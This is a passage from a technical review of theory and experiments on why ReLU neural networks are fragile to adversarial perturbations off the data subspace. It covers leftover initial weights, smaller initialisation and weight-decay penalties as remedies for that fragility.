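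This mechanism is nearly the opposite of the one Melamed and colleagues describe, because the weight on the beak is harmful when it is too small, while their off-subspace weights are harmful when they are too large. Longer training reduces both problems, but a method that simply shrinks the weights in low-variance directions would help with the off-subspace weights and could make the problem with the beak worse.

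For data on a curved manifold, Melamed and colleagues leave open the question of when a short adversarial perturbation exists at right angles to the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at a given input. Their proof does not carry over, because a direction that leaves the manifold at one input may run along it at another. Data on a circle, for example, span the whole plane, so there is no direction in which the weights stay fixed. Images may differ greatly from the flat case. Haldar and colleagues report local dimension estimates between 13 and 38 for MNIST and between 9 and 32 for CIFAR-10, far below the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the variance in each dataset. Many directions that leave the manifold at one image are therefore directions in which other images vary, and training does change the weights there.

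### Tilted boundaries and unused dimensions

The idea that fragility comes from directions in which the data hardly vary predates these theorems. Tanay and Griffin (2016) analysed it for linear classifiers in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. If the data have no variance in some direction, tilting a flat boundary towards the data along that direction changes no labels, but it shrinks every distance to the boundary by the same factor. The effect is nearly the same if the data have a little variance in that direction. In one of their examples, the variance is 10⁻⁶ in one direction and 1 in another. Tilting the weight vector from 9 to 81 degrees changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data, while typical distances to the boundary shrink by a factor of about 6.

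A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off, so the same geometry applies near each input. If the gradient's component in P has length a and its component perpendicular to P has length b, the tilt is the angle whose tangent is b/a. Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting by classifiers with too little regularisation. In the setting of Melamed and colleagues, strong tilting does not require overfitting, because b has its full size before training starts.

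Two experiments with enlarged images fit this difference. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine to tell 3s from 7s. The size of the perturbation that fooled it on 99% of test images grew from 4.6 to 31, almost in proportion to √d, so the classifier was hardly more fragile on the larger images. Haldar and colleagues trained ResNet18 networks to tell dogs from churches at 64, 128 and 320 pixels a side. The estimated dimension of the data was almost constant, but the networks became more vulnerable to a given change per pixel as the resolution rose. Such a change is about the same fraction of an image's length at every resolution, so the networks also became more fragile relative to √d. A support vector machine's weight vector is a combination of training examples, so it has no part outside their span, whereas a network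 trained by gradient steps starts with random weights in every direction. But the two experiments differ in many other ways. The proof about frozen weights also does not apply directly to a convolutional network, because the same weights act on every part of the image.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, emphasised codimension, the number of input dimensions minus the dimension of the data. A robust classifier has to be correct in a whole tube around the data, and in high codimension, balls around a realistic number of training examples fill almost none of that tube. A learner that is correct only inside the balls may therefore fail in most of the tube. But high codimension does not make every learner fragile. For two parallel flat sheets of data, one per class, the nearest-neighbour rule can be robust with far fewer examples than a learner that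 is correct only inside the balls, by a factor of at least 2¹⁶ (about 65,000) when the sheets are 32-dimensional. When all the data lie in one subspace P, the nearest-neighbour rule is immune to off-subspace perturbations of any length, since these increase the squared distances to all training examples equally. Unused dimensions make an attack possible, but the training algorithm determines whether the network is sensitive to it.

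### Does training create the steepness?

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* describes training in two phases. First, the decision boundary moves close to the image manifold, and then it forms shallow dimples that put each training example on the correct side. In this account, training develops steep gradients perpendicular to the manifold because they allow the dimples to be shallow. Melamed and colleagues found instead that the steep gradients remain from initialisation.

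The low-dimensional experiments behind the dimpled manifold do not distinguish between the two. In three dimensions, the training points lay on the plane z = 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. Every input therefore had the same nonzero component at right angles to the plane, and training could change the weights on that component as it would change a bias. In high dimensions, such an offset lets training change the weights along only one of the ℓ directions at right angles to the data, and leaves the weights along the other ℓ − 1 unchanged.

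The experiments on images give mixed evidence. Attacks restricted to the local manifold needed perturbations 3.6 to 6.2 times as long as unrestricted attacks, while attacks restricted to directions perpendicular to it needed perturbations at most 3% longer. The on-manifold part of an unrestricted perturbation made up 18% of its length for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, compared with 20% and 15% respectively for a random direction. Attacks on photographs are thus about as perpendicular to the manifold as random directions are, which is what leftover random weights would produce.

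However, the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the decision boundary of ResNet50, a deep network, fell rapidly in the first few epochs. Frozen first-layer weights alone would not cause this, because the off-subspace gradient would stay roughly constant while the outputs grew. The distance may fall because the later layers learn to amplify the first layer's response, including its random part. If so, both accounts would be partly right for deep networks.

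### Off-subspace perturbations that survive convergence

Haldar and colleagues prove that off-manifold attacks exist even at KKT points, and they argue that leftover weights are not the main cause. Their data form clusters in a low-dimensional subspace, but each cluster has its own random shift in the full input space. At a KKT point, the weights contain these shifts, so they have a part outside the original subspace.

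The perturbation adds up the off-subspace parts of the shifts, each with the sign of its cluster's label. On the √d scale, its length is at most of order d/(cτ√(Kℓ)), where K is the number of clusters, c is the share of the rarer label and τ is the standard deviation of each coordinate of a shift. If τ is of order 1 and ℓ is close to d, this bound is √(d/K)/c, the same order as in Frei and colleagues' theorem for clusters. The paper's conditions appear to allow shifts this large only if K stays fixed as d grows, which makes the bound at least of order √d.

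The result agrees with the cluster theorem because the shifts differ from cluster to cluster, so they help to identify the class, and the network learns them as it learns the cluster centres. If P is the span of all the inputs, the shifts lie inside it. The result is therefore another case of the cluster mechanism and does not contradict Melamed and colleagues. In the paper's simulations, smaller starting weights and an L2 penalty helped only slightly, as one would expect if the fragility came from learned weights.

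Haldar and colleagues also added grey borders to MNIST digits, which increases the input dimension without adding information. The perturbation needed to fool a convolutional network trained for 10 epochs shrank as the border grew, then levelled off. Leftover weights could also produce this pattern, since their effect depends on ℓ/d, which cannot exceed 1. The experiment shows that unused dimensions affect robustness but does not distinguish between the two mechanisms.

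A network can be fragile even when the data leaves no dimensions unused. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied data on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, where only one direction at each point leaves the manifold. They proved that for any model, the error rate limits the average distance to the nearest misclassified point, so even a small error rate puts misclassified points close to typical inputs. The networks they trained came close to this limit. For data of this kind, removing the part of the weights that training never changes would not make a network robust, because the remaining errors lie on the data manifold.

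## Starting from smaller weights

Training leaves the weights outside the data subspace at their starting size, so the most direct way to make them small is to start with small weights. This helps because the size of what training adds to the weights depends mainly on the outputs the network has to reach. In an untrained ReLU network without biases, the initialisation scale β does not affect robustness, because it multiplies the output and its gradient by the same factor.

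### The off-subspace gradient is proportional to β

Melamed and colleagues also consider first-layer weights with an arbitrary standard deviation β, while the output weights stay at ±1/√m. Let k again be the number of neurons that are on at an input x₀ in P. With probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the off-subspace part of the gradient has length at most

β√(2kℓ/m).

For any β, the lower bound from the previous section becomes β√(kℓ/(2m)). The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of 2, and the typical value β√(kℓ/m) lies between them. For a given share of active neurons, making β ten times smaller therefore makes the off-subspace gradient about ten times smaller.

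The paper proposes β = 1/(d√2) in place of the standard 1/√d. For d = 784, this reduces the standard deviation by a factor of about 40, from 0.036 to 0.0009. In the MNIST example, with 752 unused directions and half the neurons on, the upper bound falls from 0.98 to 0.025. For any k and ℓ, the bound at the smaller scale is at most 1/√d, or 0.036. At that slope, an output of 1 reaches zero only after the input moves a distance equal to its own length.

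### From a gradient to a guarantee

Melamed and colleagues call the gradient a proxy for robustness. Their bound on the gradient does not rule out small adversarial perturbations, because neurons may switch on as the input moves and make the output fall faster.

A cruder calculation does rule them out for this network. A perturbation z at right angles to P changes the input of neuron j by ŵ_j·z, where ŵ_j is the part of w_j that training never changes. The ReLU cannot enlarge this change, so the output changes by at most the sum of all |ŵ_j·z| divided by √m. That is no more than the Euclidean length of the list ŵ₁·z, …, ŵ_m·z. Since the ŵ_j are still independent Gaussians after training, a standard result on random matrices bounds this length by about β(√m + √ℓ)·‖z‖ for every z at once. The shortest off-subspace perturbation that flips the output therefore has length at least about

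|N(x₀)| / (β(√m + √ℓ)).

In the MNIST example, with 1,000 neurons and an output of 1, this guarantees a distance of only 0.47 at the standard scale, but 19 at the smaller one. The guarantee weakens as the width grows, although the gradient does not depend on the width. With 100,000 neurons, the guaranteed distance is about 3 even at the smaller scale.

The same calculation limits perturbations that are partly inside the subspace. In the 1,000-neuron network, an off-subspace part of length 10 changes the output by at most 0.53, so the part inside the subspace has to lower the output from 1 to 0.53 before the off-subspace part can bring it to zero. The calculation doesn't bound how hard that is, because it depends on what the network has learned.

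All these distances depend on the ratio of the output to β. In the previous section, a network with standard starting weights needed an output of 137 to put the decision boundary at a distance of √d/2 from a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. By the same estimate, starting weights 137 times smaller would give the same distance at an output of 1. An ordinary training run can therefore reach this distance from the smaller weights, though longer training from standard weights could never reach it.

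### An experiment with three layers

Melamed and colleagues tested smaller starting weights on three-layer networks, which their theorems do not cover. They trained on two datasets, one of random points from a 28-dimensional sphere in 784-dimensional space and one of the projected MNIST images from the previous section. They divided the first layer's standard starting weights by various factors and left the other layers' starting weights unchanged.

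After training, they attacked 200 randomly chosen points by projected gradient descent. This method repeatedly steps in the direction that most changes the output, moving the perturbation back into the permitted set after each step. They ran three versions of the attack, with perturbations inside the data subspace, at right angles to it, or in any direction.

With smaller starting weights, the off-subspace and unrestricted attacks needed longer perturbations, while the attack inside the subspace needed almost the same length as before. This fits the leftover-weights explanation, since training does change the weights inside the subspace. It also limits how much smaller starting weights can help. The unrestricted attack can use any perturbation inside the subspace, so the robust radius cannot exceed the distance to the boundary within the subspace. On clustered data this distance may be short,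 because small starting weights lead to neurons that average the cluster centres.

An attack of this kind finds a perturbation that changes the prediction, but it may miss a shorter one. The measured distances are therefore upper bounds on the true radii.

### Random networks are fragile at every scale

Before training, all the weights are random, and the network is fragile in more than just the unused directions. In a wide network with standard starting weights, the output at an input of length √d is approximately Gaussian with standard deviation 0.71, and the gradient also has length about 0.71. If the gradient stays nearly constant, the distance from the input to the decision boundary is distributed roughly like the absolute value of a standard Gaussian. It is below 0.7 for half of all random networks and above 2 for only 5% of them. These distances are small compared with the length of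 the input, which is 28 for d = 784.

The gradient does stay nearly constant over such distances. A perturbation of length 1 typically changes a neuron's input by about 1/√d, while that input is of order 1, so few neurons switch on or off. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) used this to prove a theorem in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*. For ReLU networks somewhat wider than d but not exponentially wide, a single step of length about 1 along the gradient flips the output with high probability.

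They also remark that a step along Σ v_j w_j, which is the same direction for every input, would work in place of the gradient. The universal perturbation of Melamed and colleagues points along the off-subspace part of this sum. Training changes only the rest of the sum, so their attack uses what remains of the network's initial vulnerability.

Earlier, Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* that, when every layer is much narrower than the one before, perturbations of length about ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flip the output of most networks at most inputs. They note that the variance of the weights makes no difference. The theorem holds for any distribution of inputs, including those for which a robust classifier exists. They also trained networks with two to eight layers to tell odd from even MNIST digits, with each image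 scaled to length 28. For most of the 1,000 examples they tried on the trained networks, gradient descent found an adversarial perturbation only a few units long.

In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) extended the result to any fixed number of layers, without requiring each layer to be narrower than the last. The number of layers has to stay fixed as d grows, because if it increases like a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function with some fixed probability. A function whose sign never changes has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless for classification.

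*Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) removed the upper limit on the width and allowed many other activation functions. For some of these, the scale does matter. Suppose each neuron outputs max(0, t − 1), where t is its weighted input. If the inputs are much shorter than √d, all the neurons are below the threshold and no small perturbation changes the output. Very small starting weights would have the same effect. But if every neuron is off at every training point, the first layer receives no gradient, so a network made robust in this way would be unable to learn.

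### Training that barely moves the weights

In the lazy regime, where the weights hardly change, training does not remove the vulnerability that a network has at its random start. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* for two-layer ReLU networks with fixed output weights of ±1/√m. Their inputs have length 1 and their starting weights have standard deviation 1, which corresponds to β = 1/√d for inputs of length √d.

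Their theorem covers every network whose weight vectors have each moved at most C₀/√m from their start, for a constant C₀. With high probability over the starting weights, one step from a given input along the gradient flips the output for all these networks at once. On the √d scale, the step has length of order 1. Moving the weights this little changes the output by at most C₀ and switches only about C₀√m of the m neurons, so the gradient keeps most of its random starting value. The theorem does not depend on the training algorithm, so it also applies to *adversarial training*, which trains a network on perturbed inputs, as long as the weights stay close to their start.

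The width must be at least d^2.4 and at most of order exp(d^0.24). Ignoring constants, both conditions can hold only when the input dimension d is above about 3 million, so the experiments are better evidence for networks of ordinary size. Wang and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 neurons to tell the MNIST digits 0 and 1 apart, and stopped training if any weight vector left the permitted region. All the networks had test errors below 1%. As the image size increased from 25 to 784 pixels, the shortest gradient step that succeeded as an attack, measured as a fraction of the input's length, fell roughly like 1/√d. When they let the weights move further, the attack needed a longer step.

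Adversarial training showed a sharper transition. For 784-pixel images and perturbations of length 5.6 on the √d scale, robust accuracy dropped to zero when the weights were only allowed to move well below 25/√m. Slightly above this value, adversarial training could produce networks that withstood every attack in the test. Letting the weights move farther from their initial values therefore made robustness possible, though these runs do not show whether ordinary training would have found robust networks.

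A network trained from smaller starting weights leaves this neighbourhood. If half the neurons are on at an input of length 1, each of them has to move by about 2/√m to change the output by 1. From a standard start, this is well inside the region with C₀ = 10. If the start is 40 times smaller, we can multiply all the first-layer weights by 40 without changing any labels. The start then has the standard size, and the movement becomes 80/√m. The network is therefore no longer close to its random start in the theorem's sense, though this does not prove that it is robust.

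The theorem also completes the calculation for lazy training on clusters, which gave a radius of about 2√(d/K) for a network whose output is zero everywhere at the start. With an ordinary random start, the network's initial function remains after lazy training, and the radius falls to order 1.

### What the starting function adds

Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, calculated this contribution exactly in a regression problem. The network has to learn a quadratic function of Gaussian inputs from unlimited training data. Its neurons square their inputs instead of applying a ReLU, and its width grows in proportion to d. They measured fragility by the average squared length of the gradient.

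In lazy training, the network computes its starting function plus a learned correction. In the limit of large d, the average squared gradient is the sum of the two parts' average squared gradients, but the test error is the same as if the starting function were absent. The starting function therefore adds fragility that can't be detected from test error. Its contribution to the squared gradient depends on its size relative to the function the network has to learn, so reducing β removes that contribution.

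When gradient descent fully trains the same kind of network, the starting weights have no effect in the limit. This is consistent with the theorem of Melamed and colleagues because Gaussian inputs vary in every direction, which leaves no unused directions in which the weights could keep their starting values.

### Width, depth and average measures

The effect of width is harder to establish, partly because different papers measure different things. *Robustness in deep learning* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) bounds the average first-order change in the output under a random perturbation of a given length. For lazily trained ReLU networks, its upper bound first rises with width, then falls and levels off. Earlier upper bounds, by Huang and colleagues and by Wu and colleagues, kept growing roughly with the square root of the width. These results are compatible, because an upper bound that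 grows with width does not prove that robustness declines.

The newer bound levels off at a value consistent with the theorems on random networks. With inputs of length 1 and ordinary starting weights, this value corresponds to a gradient of order 1, while the network's initial output is of order 1/√d. The decision boundary is therefore about 1/√d from the input. For inputs of length √d, that distance becomes order 1, as Bubeck and colleagues found.

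Dohmatob and Bietti also find that a narrow network's gradient grows with width, because a wider network learns more of the target function, which is itself steep. In their simplest case, without the starting function, a lazily trained network with d/2 neurons has half the squared gradient of the target function and half the squared error of a network that always outputs zero. Once the width exceeds d, neither quantity changes further. The extra steepness belongs to the target function, and a classifier with well-separated classes need not have it.

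In Zhu and colleagues' results, the effect of depth depends on the starting scale. Their bound shrinks by a factor of √2 with each additional layer under *LeCun initialisation*, which gives the weights of a layer with n inputs a standard deviation of √(1/n). The bound grows like a power of the depth under *He initialisation*, which uses √(2/n). In their experiments on fully connected networks with two to ten layers, the measured averages changed with depth in the predicted directions.

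That does not make deep networks with LeCun initialisation more robust, because the measure ignores the size of the output. In a ReLU network without biases, the output equals the dot product of the input with the gradient, so when the gradient shrinks, the output shrinks with it. The distance to the decision boundary depends on the ratio of the output to the gradient's size, which need not increase.

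Their comparison of starting scales in two-layer networks is more useful. On MNIST, networks that started with standard deviation 1/m² had a much lower average sensitivity after training than lazily trained ones, and this sensitivity fell further as the width grew. Their theorem covers only the early stage of training, when the outputs are still close to zero and a small gradient is expected. The experiment supports starting from smaller weights, but it tested random perturbations, which are much weaker than adversarial ones.

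*If You Want to Be Robust, Be Wary of Initialization* (2025) links adversarial robustness to the number of training epochs as well as the starting weights, and concludes that more epochs can improve performance on clean data while reducing robustness. In Lyu and Li's MNIST experiment, however, longer training increased robustness, and it should also help against off-subspace perturbations when the output weights are fixed. Which effect is stronger may depend on how much of a network's sensitivity comes from its starting weights rather than from what it has learned.

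### What small starting weights cost

If all the layers start small, training begins slowly. Suppose the weights in each of L layers have size a, relative to the size they need to reach. The gradient for one layer contains the product of the other L − 1 layers, so a grows at a rate proportional to a^(L−1). With two layers, this growth is exponential, and the time to grow from a to 1 is proportional to ln(1/a). With more layers, the time is proportional to (a^(−(L−2)) − 1)/(L − 2). The table compares two starting sizes, in arbitrary units of time.

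| Layers | Time from a = 0.1 | Time from a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | 333 | 333,333 |

Starting with weights ten times smaller therefore doubles the time in a two-layer network and multiplies it by about 1,000 in a five-layer one. Larger steps can recover some of this time, but may become unstable once the weights have grown. Very small initial weights can also prevent a network from ever fitting its data, as in the example Boursier and Flammarion constructed.

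Signals also shrink as they pass through a deep network. Zhu and colleagues point out that a ReLU layer with LeCun initialisation halves the signal's squared length, which makes deep networks difficult to train. After 20 such layers, the signal is about 1,000 times shorter. Dividing every layer's weights by 3 would shrink it by a further factor of 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. He initialisation compensates for the loss in each layer, but reducing the weights in every layer makes the signal shrink again.

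Shrinking only the first layer, as Melamed and colleagues did in their three-layer experiment, avoids most of these drawbacks. The first layer's gradient depends on the later layers, which keep their normal size, so its weights grow quickly from the first steps. The later layers receive a weak signal only until those weights have grown. When the data lie in a subspace, the weights that training leaves untouched are also in the first layer, because only that layer multiplies the input directly.

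## Penalising the size of the weights

An L2 penalty adds (λ/2)·‖θ‖² to the loss, where λ sets its strength. It shrinks the weights during training, so it can remove their random part outside the data subspace even if the starting weights have the standard size. The penalty is unlikely to help on clustered data, because networks that average the cluster centres have a much smaller norm than the robust network.

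### The same effect as a smaller start

The gradient of the penalty with respect to w_j is λw_j. The loss itself contributes nothing outside the data subspace P, so each step of size η simply multiplies ŵ_j, the off-subspace part of w_j, by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, ŵ_j is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value. In their Theorem 6.2, Melamed and colleagues conclude that the off-subspace gradient at an input in P has length at most

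(1 − ηλ)^T · √(2kℓ/(md)),

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), where k of the m neurons are on and ℓ directions are unused. An unpenalised network whose starting weights have standard deviation (1 − ηλ)^T/√d has the same bound. The equivalence holds only outside P. Inside P, the penalty also affects what the network learns.

The bound falls to 1/√d once (1 − ηλ)^T is at most 1/√(2d), which takes about ln(2d)/(2ηλ) steps. For d = 784, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, that is about 74,000 steps, or almost 160 passes through the 60,000 MNIST training images in batches of 128.

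The number of steps grows only with the logarithm of d, so large images need only slightly more steps. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, about 98,000 steps make the off-subspace gradient 137 times smaller. A point where the network outputs 1 is then as far from the boundary as a point with an output of 137 would be without a penalty.

These step counts depend on the optimiser. Momentum, which carries over part of each step into the next, makes the decay about ten times faster at the usual setting of 0.9, so it takes 7,400 steps instead of 74,000. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam divide each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) notes that, for these optimisers, an L2 penalty is not equivalent to weight decay, which multiplies the weights directly by a factor below 1.

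If a pixel is zero in every image, its weights receive only the penalty's gradient, λw. Adam's division cancels λ, so each weight moves towards zero by about η per step, however weak the penalty. AdamW, a version of Adam that applies the decay separately, instead multiplies these weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, as in the theorem. With η = 0.001 and λ = 0.01, AdamW would take about 370,000 steps to reach the 1/√d bound for d = 784.

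### Experiments in two and three dimensions

Melamed and colleagues plotted the decision boundary after default training, training from smaller weights and training with a penalty. They trained all the layers and stopped when the smallest correct-label output reached a fixed value, which was 0.3 in most experiments and 0.1 in the third experiment below. The networks therefore had similar outputs at the points closest to being misclassified.

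| Data | Network | Starting weights divided by | Penalty λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points on the line y = x in the plane | 2 layers, width 100 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 25 points on the plane z = 0.5 in space | 2 layers, width 4,000 | 3.5 (first layer) | 0.8 (first layer) |
| 25 points on the plane z = 0 in space | 2 layers, width 400 | 3 | 0.005 |
| 7 points on the line y = x in the plane | 5 layers, width 100 | 3 | 0.01 |

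After default training, a small step at right angles to the data was enough to cross the boundary. Smaller starting weights and the penalty both moved the boundary farther from the data in that direction. In the last two experiments, the boundary became almost perpendicular to the data, so moving an input off the line or plane at a right angle hardly brought it closer to the other class.

The pictures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large its effect is. They include no measured distances, and with a single unused direction the theorem's guarantee holds with only 6% probability. The theorem also does not apply to the plane z = 0.5, which does not pass through the origin. The five-layer result is the most useful of the four because the theorem does not cover deeper networks.

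### What a weak penalty leads to on clusters

*Regularization Matters* (Wei, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proves that the margin of the best penalised network approaches the largest possible margin as λ tends to zero. The theorem holds for the logistic loss and any homogeneous network that can classify the training data correctly.

A short calculation with the exponential loss shows why. Suppose that every training point has the same correct-label output, γs, where γ is the parameter-space margin and s = ‖θ‖². The penalised loss is then e^(−γs) + λs/2. For a given γ, the best s makes the first term equal to λ/(2γ), and the penalised loss is

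(λ/(2γ)) · (1 + ln(2γ/λ)).

When λ is below 2γ, this expression decreases as γ increases, so the direction with the largest margin has the lowest penalised loss.

Together with the cluster theorem, this result implies that a weak penalty does not make the best network robust, although neither paper draws this conclusion. A maximum-margin network is a KKT point, and Frei and colleagues proved that on suitable clusters every KKT point is vulnerable to one shared perturbation of order √(d/k), where k here is the number of clusters. The perturbation takes the output at a typical positive input to −1 or below, which is far enough below zero that it also flips the output of any network whose rescaled weights are close enough to the maximum-margin ones. For a given training set, the best penalised network is therefore vulnerable once λ is small enough, but the argument gives no value for this threshold.

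It also concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent may not reach. Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy version of gradient descent gets close to this minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but only for infinitely wide two-layer networks with a differentiable activation, which excludes the ReLU.

An example suggests that λ need not be tiny for the penalty to favour the averaging network. The example has d = 10,000 and 26 orthogonal centres, 13 for each label, and both the robust and averaging networks are scaled to output ±1 at the centres. After balancing the layers, ½‖θ‖² is 26 for the robust network, which has one neuron per cluster, and 0.072 for the averaging network. The biases account for almost all of the 26. With λ = 0.0005 and the exponential loss averaged over the training examples, the best multiple of the robust network has a penalised loss of 0.069, compared with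 0.0004 for the best multiple of the averaging network.

The penalty also takes a network out of the lazy regime. Wei and colleagues trained a two-layer network from large starting weights on 200 examples with 20 inputs each, for 20,000 steps. Without a penalty, few neurons switched on or off at the training points. With λ = 0.0005, many more did, and both the margin and the test accuracy improved. On clustered data, leaving the lazy regime would remove the fragility of the random starting function, but the network may then learn features that are averages of cluster centres.

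### A penalty of fixed strength

At a fixed λ, the weights settle at a finite size, and the maximum-margin theorem no longer describes the limit. The stationarity condition has almost the same form, however. Let q_i be the correct-label output at training point i, and let g_i be the size of the loss's derivative there, which is e^(−q_i) for the exponential loss and 1/(1 + e^(q_i)) for the logistic loss. If the derivative of the penalised loss with respect to w_j is zero, then

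w_j = v_j · Σ_i (g_i/λ) y_i s_ij x_i.

This is the KKT equation with g_i/λ in place of the multiplier λ_i. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization* (2025) derives the corresponding equation for squared error, in which the prediction error y_i − N(x_i) replaces y_i g_i.

The KKT equation for the biases changes in the same way, so it still rules out the network with one neuron per cluster, which needs negative biases. If the penalty leaves out the biases, the equation requires Σ_i g_i y_i s_ij to be zero for every neuron, which is impossible when all its terms have the same sign. Training therefore cannot settle at this network for any λ, though the argument does not rule out other robust networks.

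A full proof of vulnerability at fixed λ would need to replace one step of the cluster proof. At a KKT point, a training point with an output above 1 has a multiplier of zero, which caps the network's total response to each cluster. At fixed λ, every point has a positive weight g_i, but the exponential loss provides a softer cap, since raising an output by 1 divides the point's weight by e. If one tight cluster has twice as many examples as another, their outputs should therefore differ by only about ln 2, or 0.7. Completing the proof would require turning this estimate into upper and lower bounds for every cluster and showing that the penalty leaves no cluster misclassified.

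With a very strong penalty, the network again learns averages. All the outputs are close to zero, and g_i is close to ½ for the logistic loss, so w_j is a multiple of the sum of y_i x_i over the points that activate the neuron. This is the same sum that neurons turn towards in the alignment phase. For a neuron that is active on all the positive clusters and inactive on the negative ones, the sum points along the class average. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) describes the same effect in logistic regression. When a penalty keeps the weights small, the loss is almost linear over the data, correctly classified examples count nearly as much as the others, and the weight vector ends up close to the difference between the two class means.

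Experiments that reconstruct training data from a network's weights give indirect evidence that penalised networks come close to satisfying the stationarity equation. The method searches for inputs and multipliers that satisfy the KKT equation for the given weights. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extends it to several classes. Earlier work had succeeded only for networks whose first layer started from small weights. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) found that weight decay makes reconstruction possible from standard starting weights too, even for some networks that misclassify part of their training set. This is expected if weight decay removes the random part of the weights, which is not a combination of training inputs. Some strengths of weight decay also put more training points on the margin.

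However, deep networks may have this structure even without the penalty. *ImpMIA* (2025) uses the KKT equation to guess which images were in a network's training set, and it was equally accurate overall on CIFAR-10 networks whether or not they were trained with weight decay.

### Penalties on other quantities

Other penalties limit how fast the output can change as the input moves. Rescaling a network changes this rate but not its robustness, so the table compares the two networks from the example above when both are scaled to output ±1 at every centre. For each centre μ_q, the robust network has a neuron with weights 2μ_q/d and bias −1. The averaging network has two neurons and no biases.

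| Quantity | What it limits | One neuron per cluster | Averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2, weights and biases | Slope at every input | 26 | 0.072 |
| L2, weights only | Slope at every input | 0.52 | 0.072 |
| L1 path norm, each centre on its own coordinate | Output change when no coordinate changes by more than 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| L1 path norm, centres with random ±1 coordinates | The same | 52 | 5.9 |
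| Product of spectral norms | Slope at every input | 0.10 | 0.051 |
| Length of the input gradient | Slope at the training inputs | 0.02 | 0.036 to 0.051 |

Only the input gradient is smaller for the robust network.

The L1 path norm multiplies the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input coordinate to the output, then adds up the products. With output weights fixed at ±1, an L1 penalty on the first layer has the same value. If each centre lies on its own coordinate, averaging the centres does not reduce the norm, because their absolute values add up. The robust network's norm is still twice as large, since a neuron with bias −1 needs weights twice as large to output 1. If the centres overlap on many coordinates, positive and negative entries partly cancel in the average, which makes the averaging network's norm much smaller.

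An L1 penalty is suited to defending against attacks that can change every pixel by a small amount. Galloway and colleagues trained logistic regression to distinguish the MNIST digits 3 and 7, then changed every pixel by up to a quarter of its range. At the same penalty strength, the error was 43% with an L1 penalty and 64% with an L2 penalty. However, a much stronger L1 penalty concentrated the weights on so few pixels that changing a handful of them reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance.

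The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The product of the layers' spectral norms is an upper bound on the network's slope at every input. For the robust network this bound is 0.10, and the slope reaches it only where all 26 neurons are on, for example at the sum of all the centres. Near typical data only one neuron is on, and the slope is 0.02. A spectral penalty therefore penalises the robust network for being steep in a region that contains no data.

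Penalising the input gradient at the training points favours the robust network's separate neurons over averaging. The robust network's gradient has length 2/√d however many clusters there are, while the averaging network's grows like √(k/d). But the penalty doesn't favour the thresholds that make the network as robust as possible, because neurons that are off don't contribute to the gradient, even if they are about to switch on. For example, raising the robust network's biases from −1 to −0.04, and reducing its weights to keep the outputs at the centres at ±1, lowers the gradient's length from 0.02 to 0.0104. The robust radius also falls, from 71 to 39, because a short perturbation now switches on all 13 neurons of the opposite label.

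A bound for smooth losses has the same limitation. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, take it from work by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. If a successful attack has to raise the loss by c, the perturbation has length at least

c/‖g‖ − 2κc²/‖g‖³,

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and κ is its largest curvature. A small gradient guarantees little if the curvature is high. In a ReLU network, the kinks where neurons switch on play the part of the curvature.

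### Measurements of weight decay and robustness

Experiments on deeper networks have had mixed results on whether weight decay improves robustness. Zimmer and Karame varied weight decay from 0.000001 to 0.01 in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, keeping the other settings fixed. They used two attacks that do not need access to the network's weights, and allowed each colour value to change by up to 8 out of 255. The transfer attack builds adversarial examples on other networks and applies them to the target, while the query attack tries changes on the target itself, up to 500 times per image.

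Weaker weight decay helped against transfer attacks. Ensembles whose members were trained on separate parts of the data reached 65% robust accuracy at λ = 0.000002, with 77% accuracy on unmodified images. Ensembles trained on the full data reached only about 27% robust accuracy. Against query attacks, stronger decay helped the ensembles trained on separate parts, whose robust accuracy ranged from 32% to 46%. Ensembles trained on the full data stayed between 36% and 42% for almost all decay strengths.

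Zimmer and Karame explain the transfer result by arguing that strong weight decay makes a network smoother and its gradients more similar to those of the networks the attacker uses to build the examples. Given the theorems, another reason may be that a penalty removes what is left of the random initialisation, which differs from network to network, and leaves the part of the weights that comes from the shared data. On clustered data, that part makes every network vulnerable to the same perturbation.

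Galloway and colleagues had found a modest benefit from an L2 penalty in 2018. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with and without a penalty of 0.001, then attacked both versions using projected gradient descent with full access to the weights. For changes of less than 16 out of 255 per colour value, the penalised network was usually 3 to 6 percentage points more accurate. For larger changes the unpenalised network did better, but accuracy had already fallen to about 15%.

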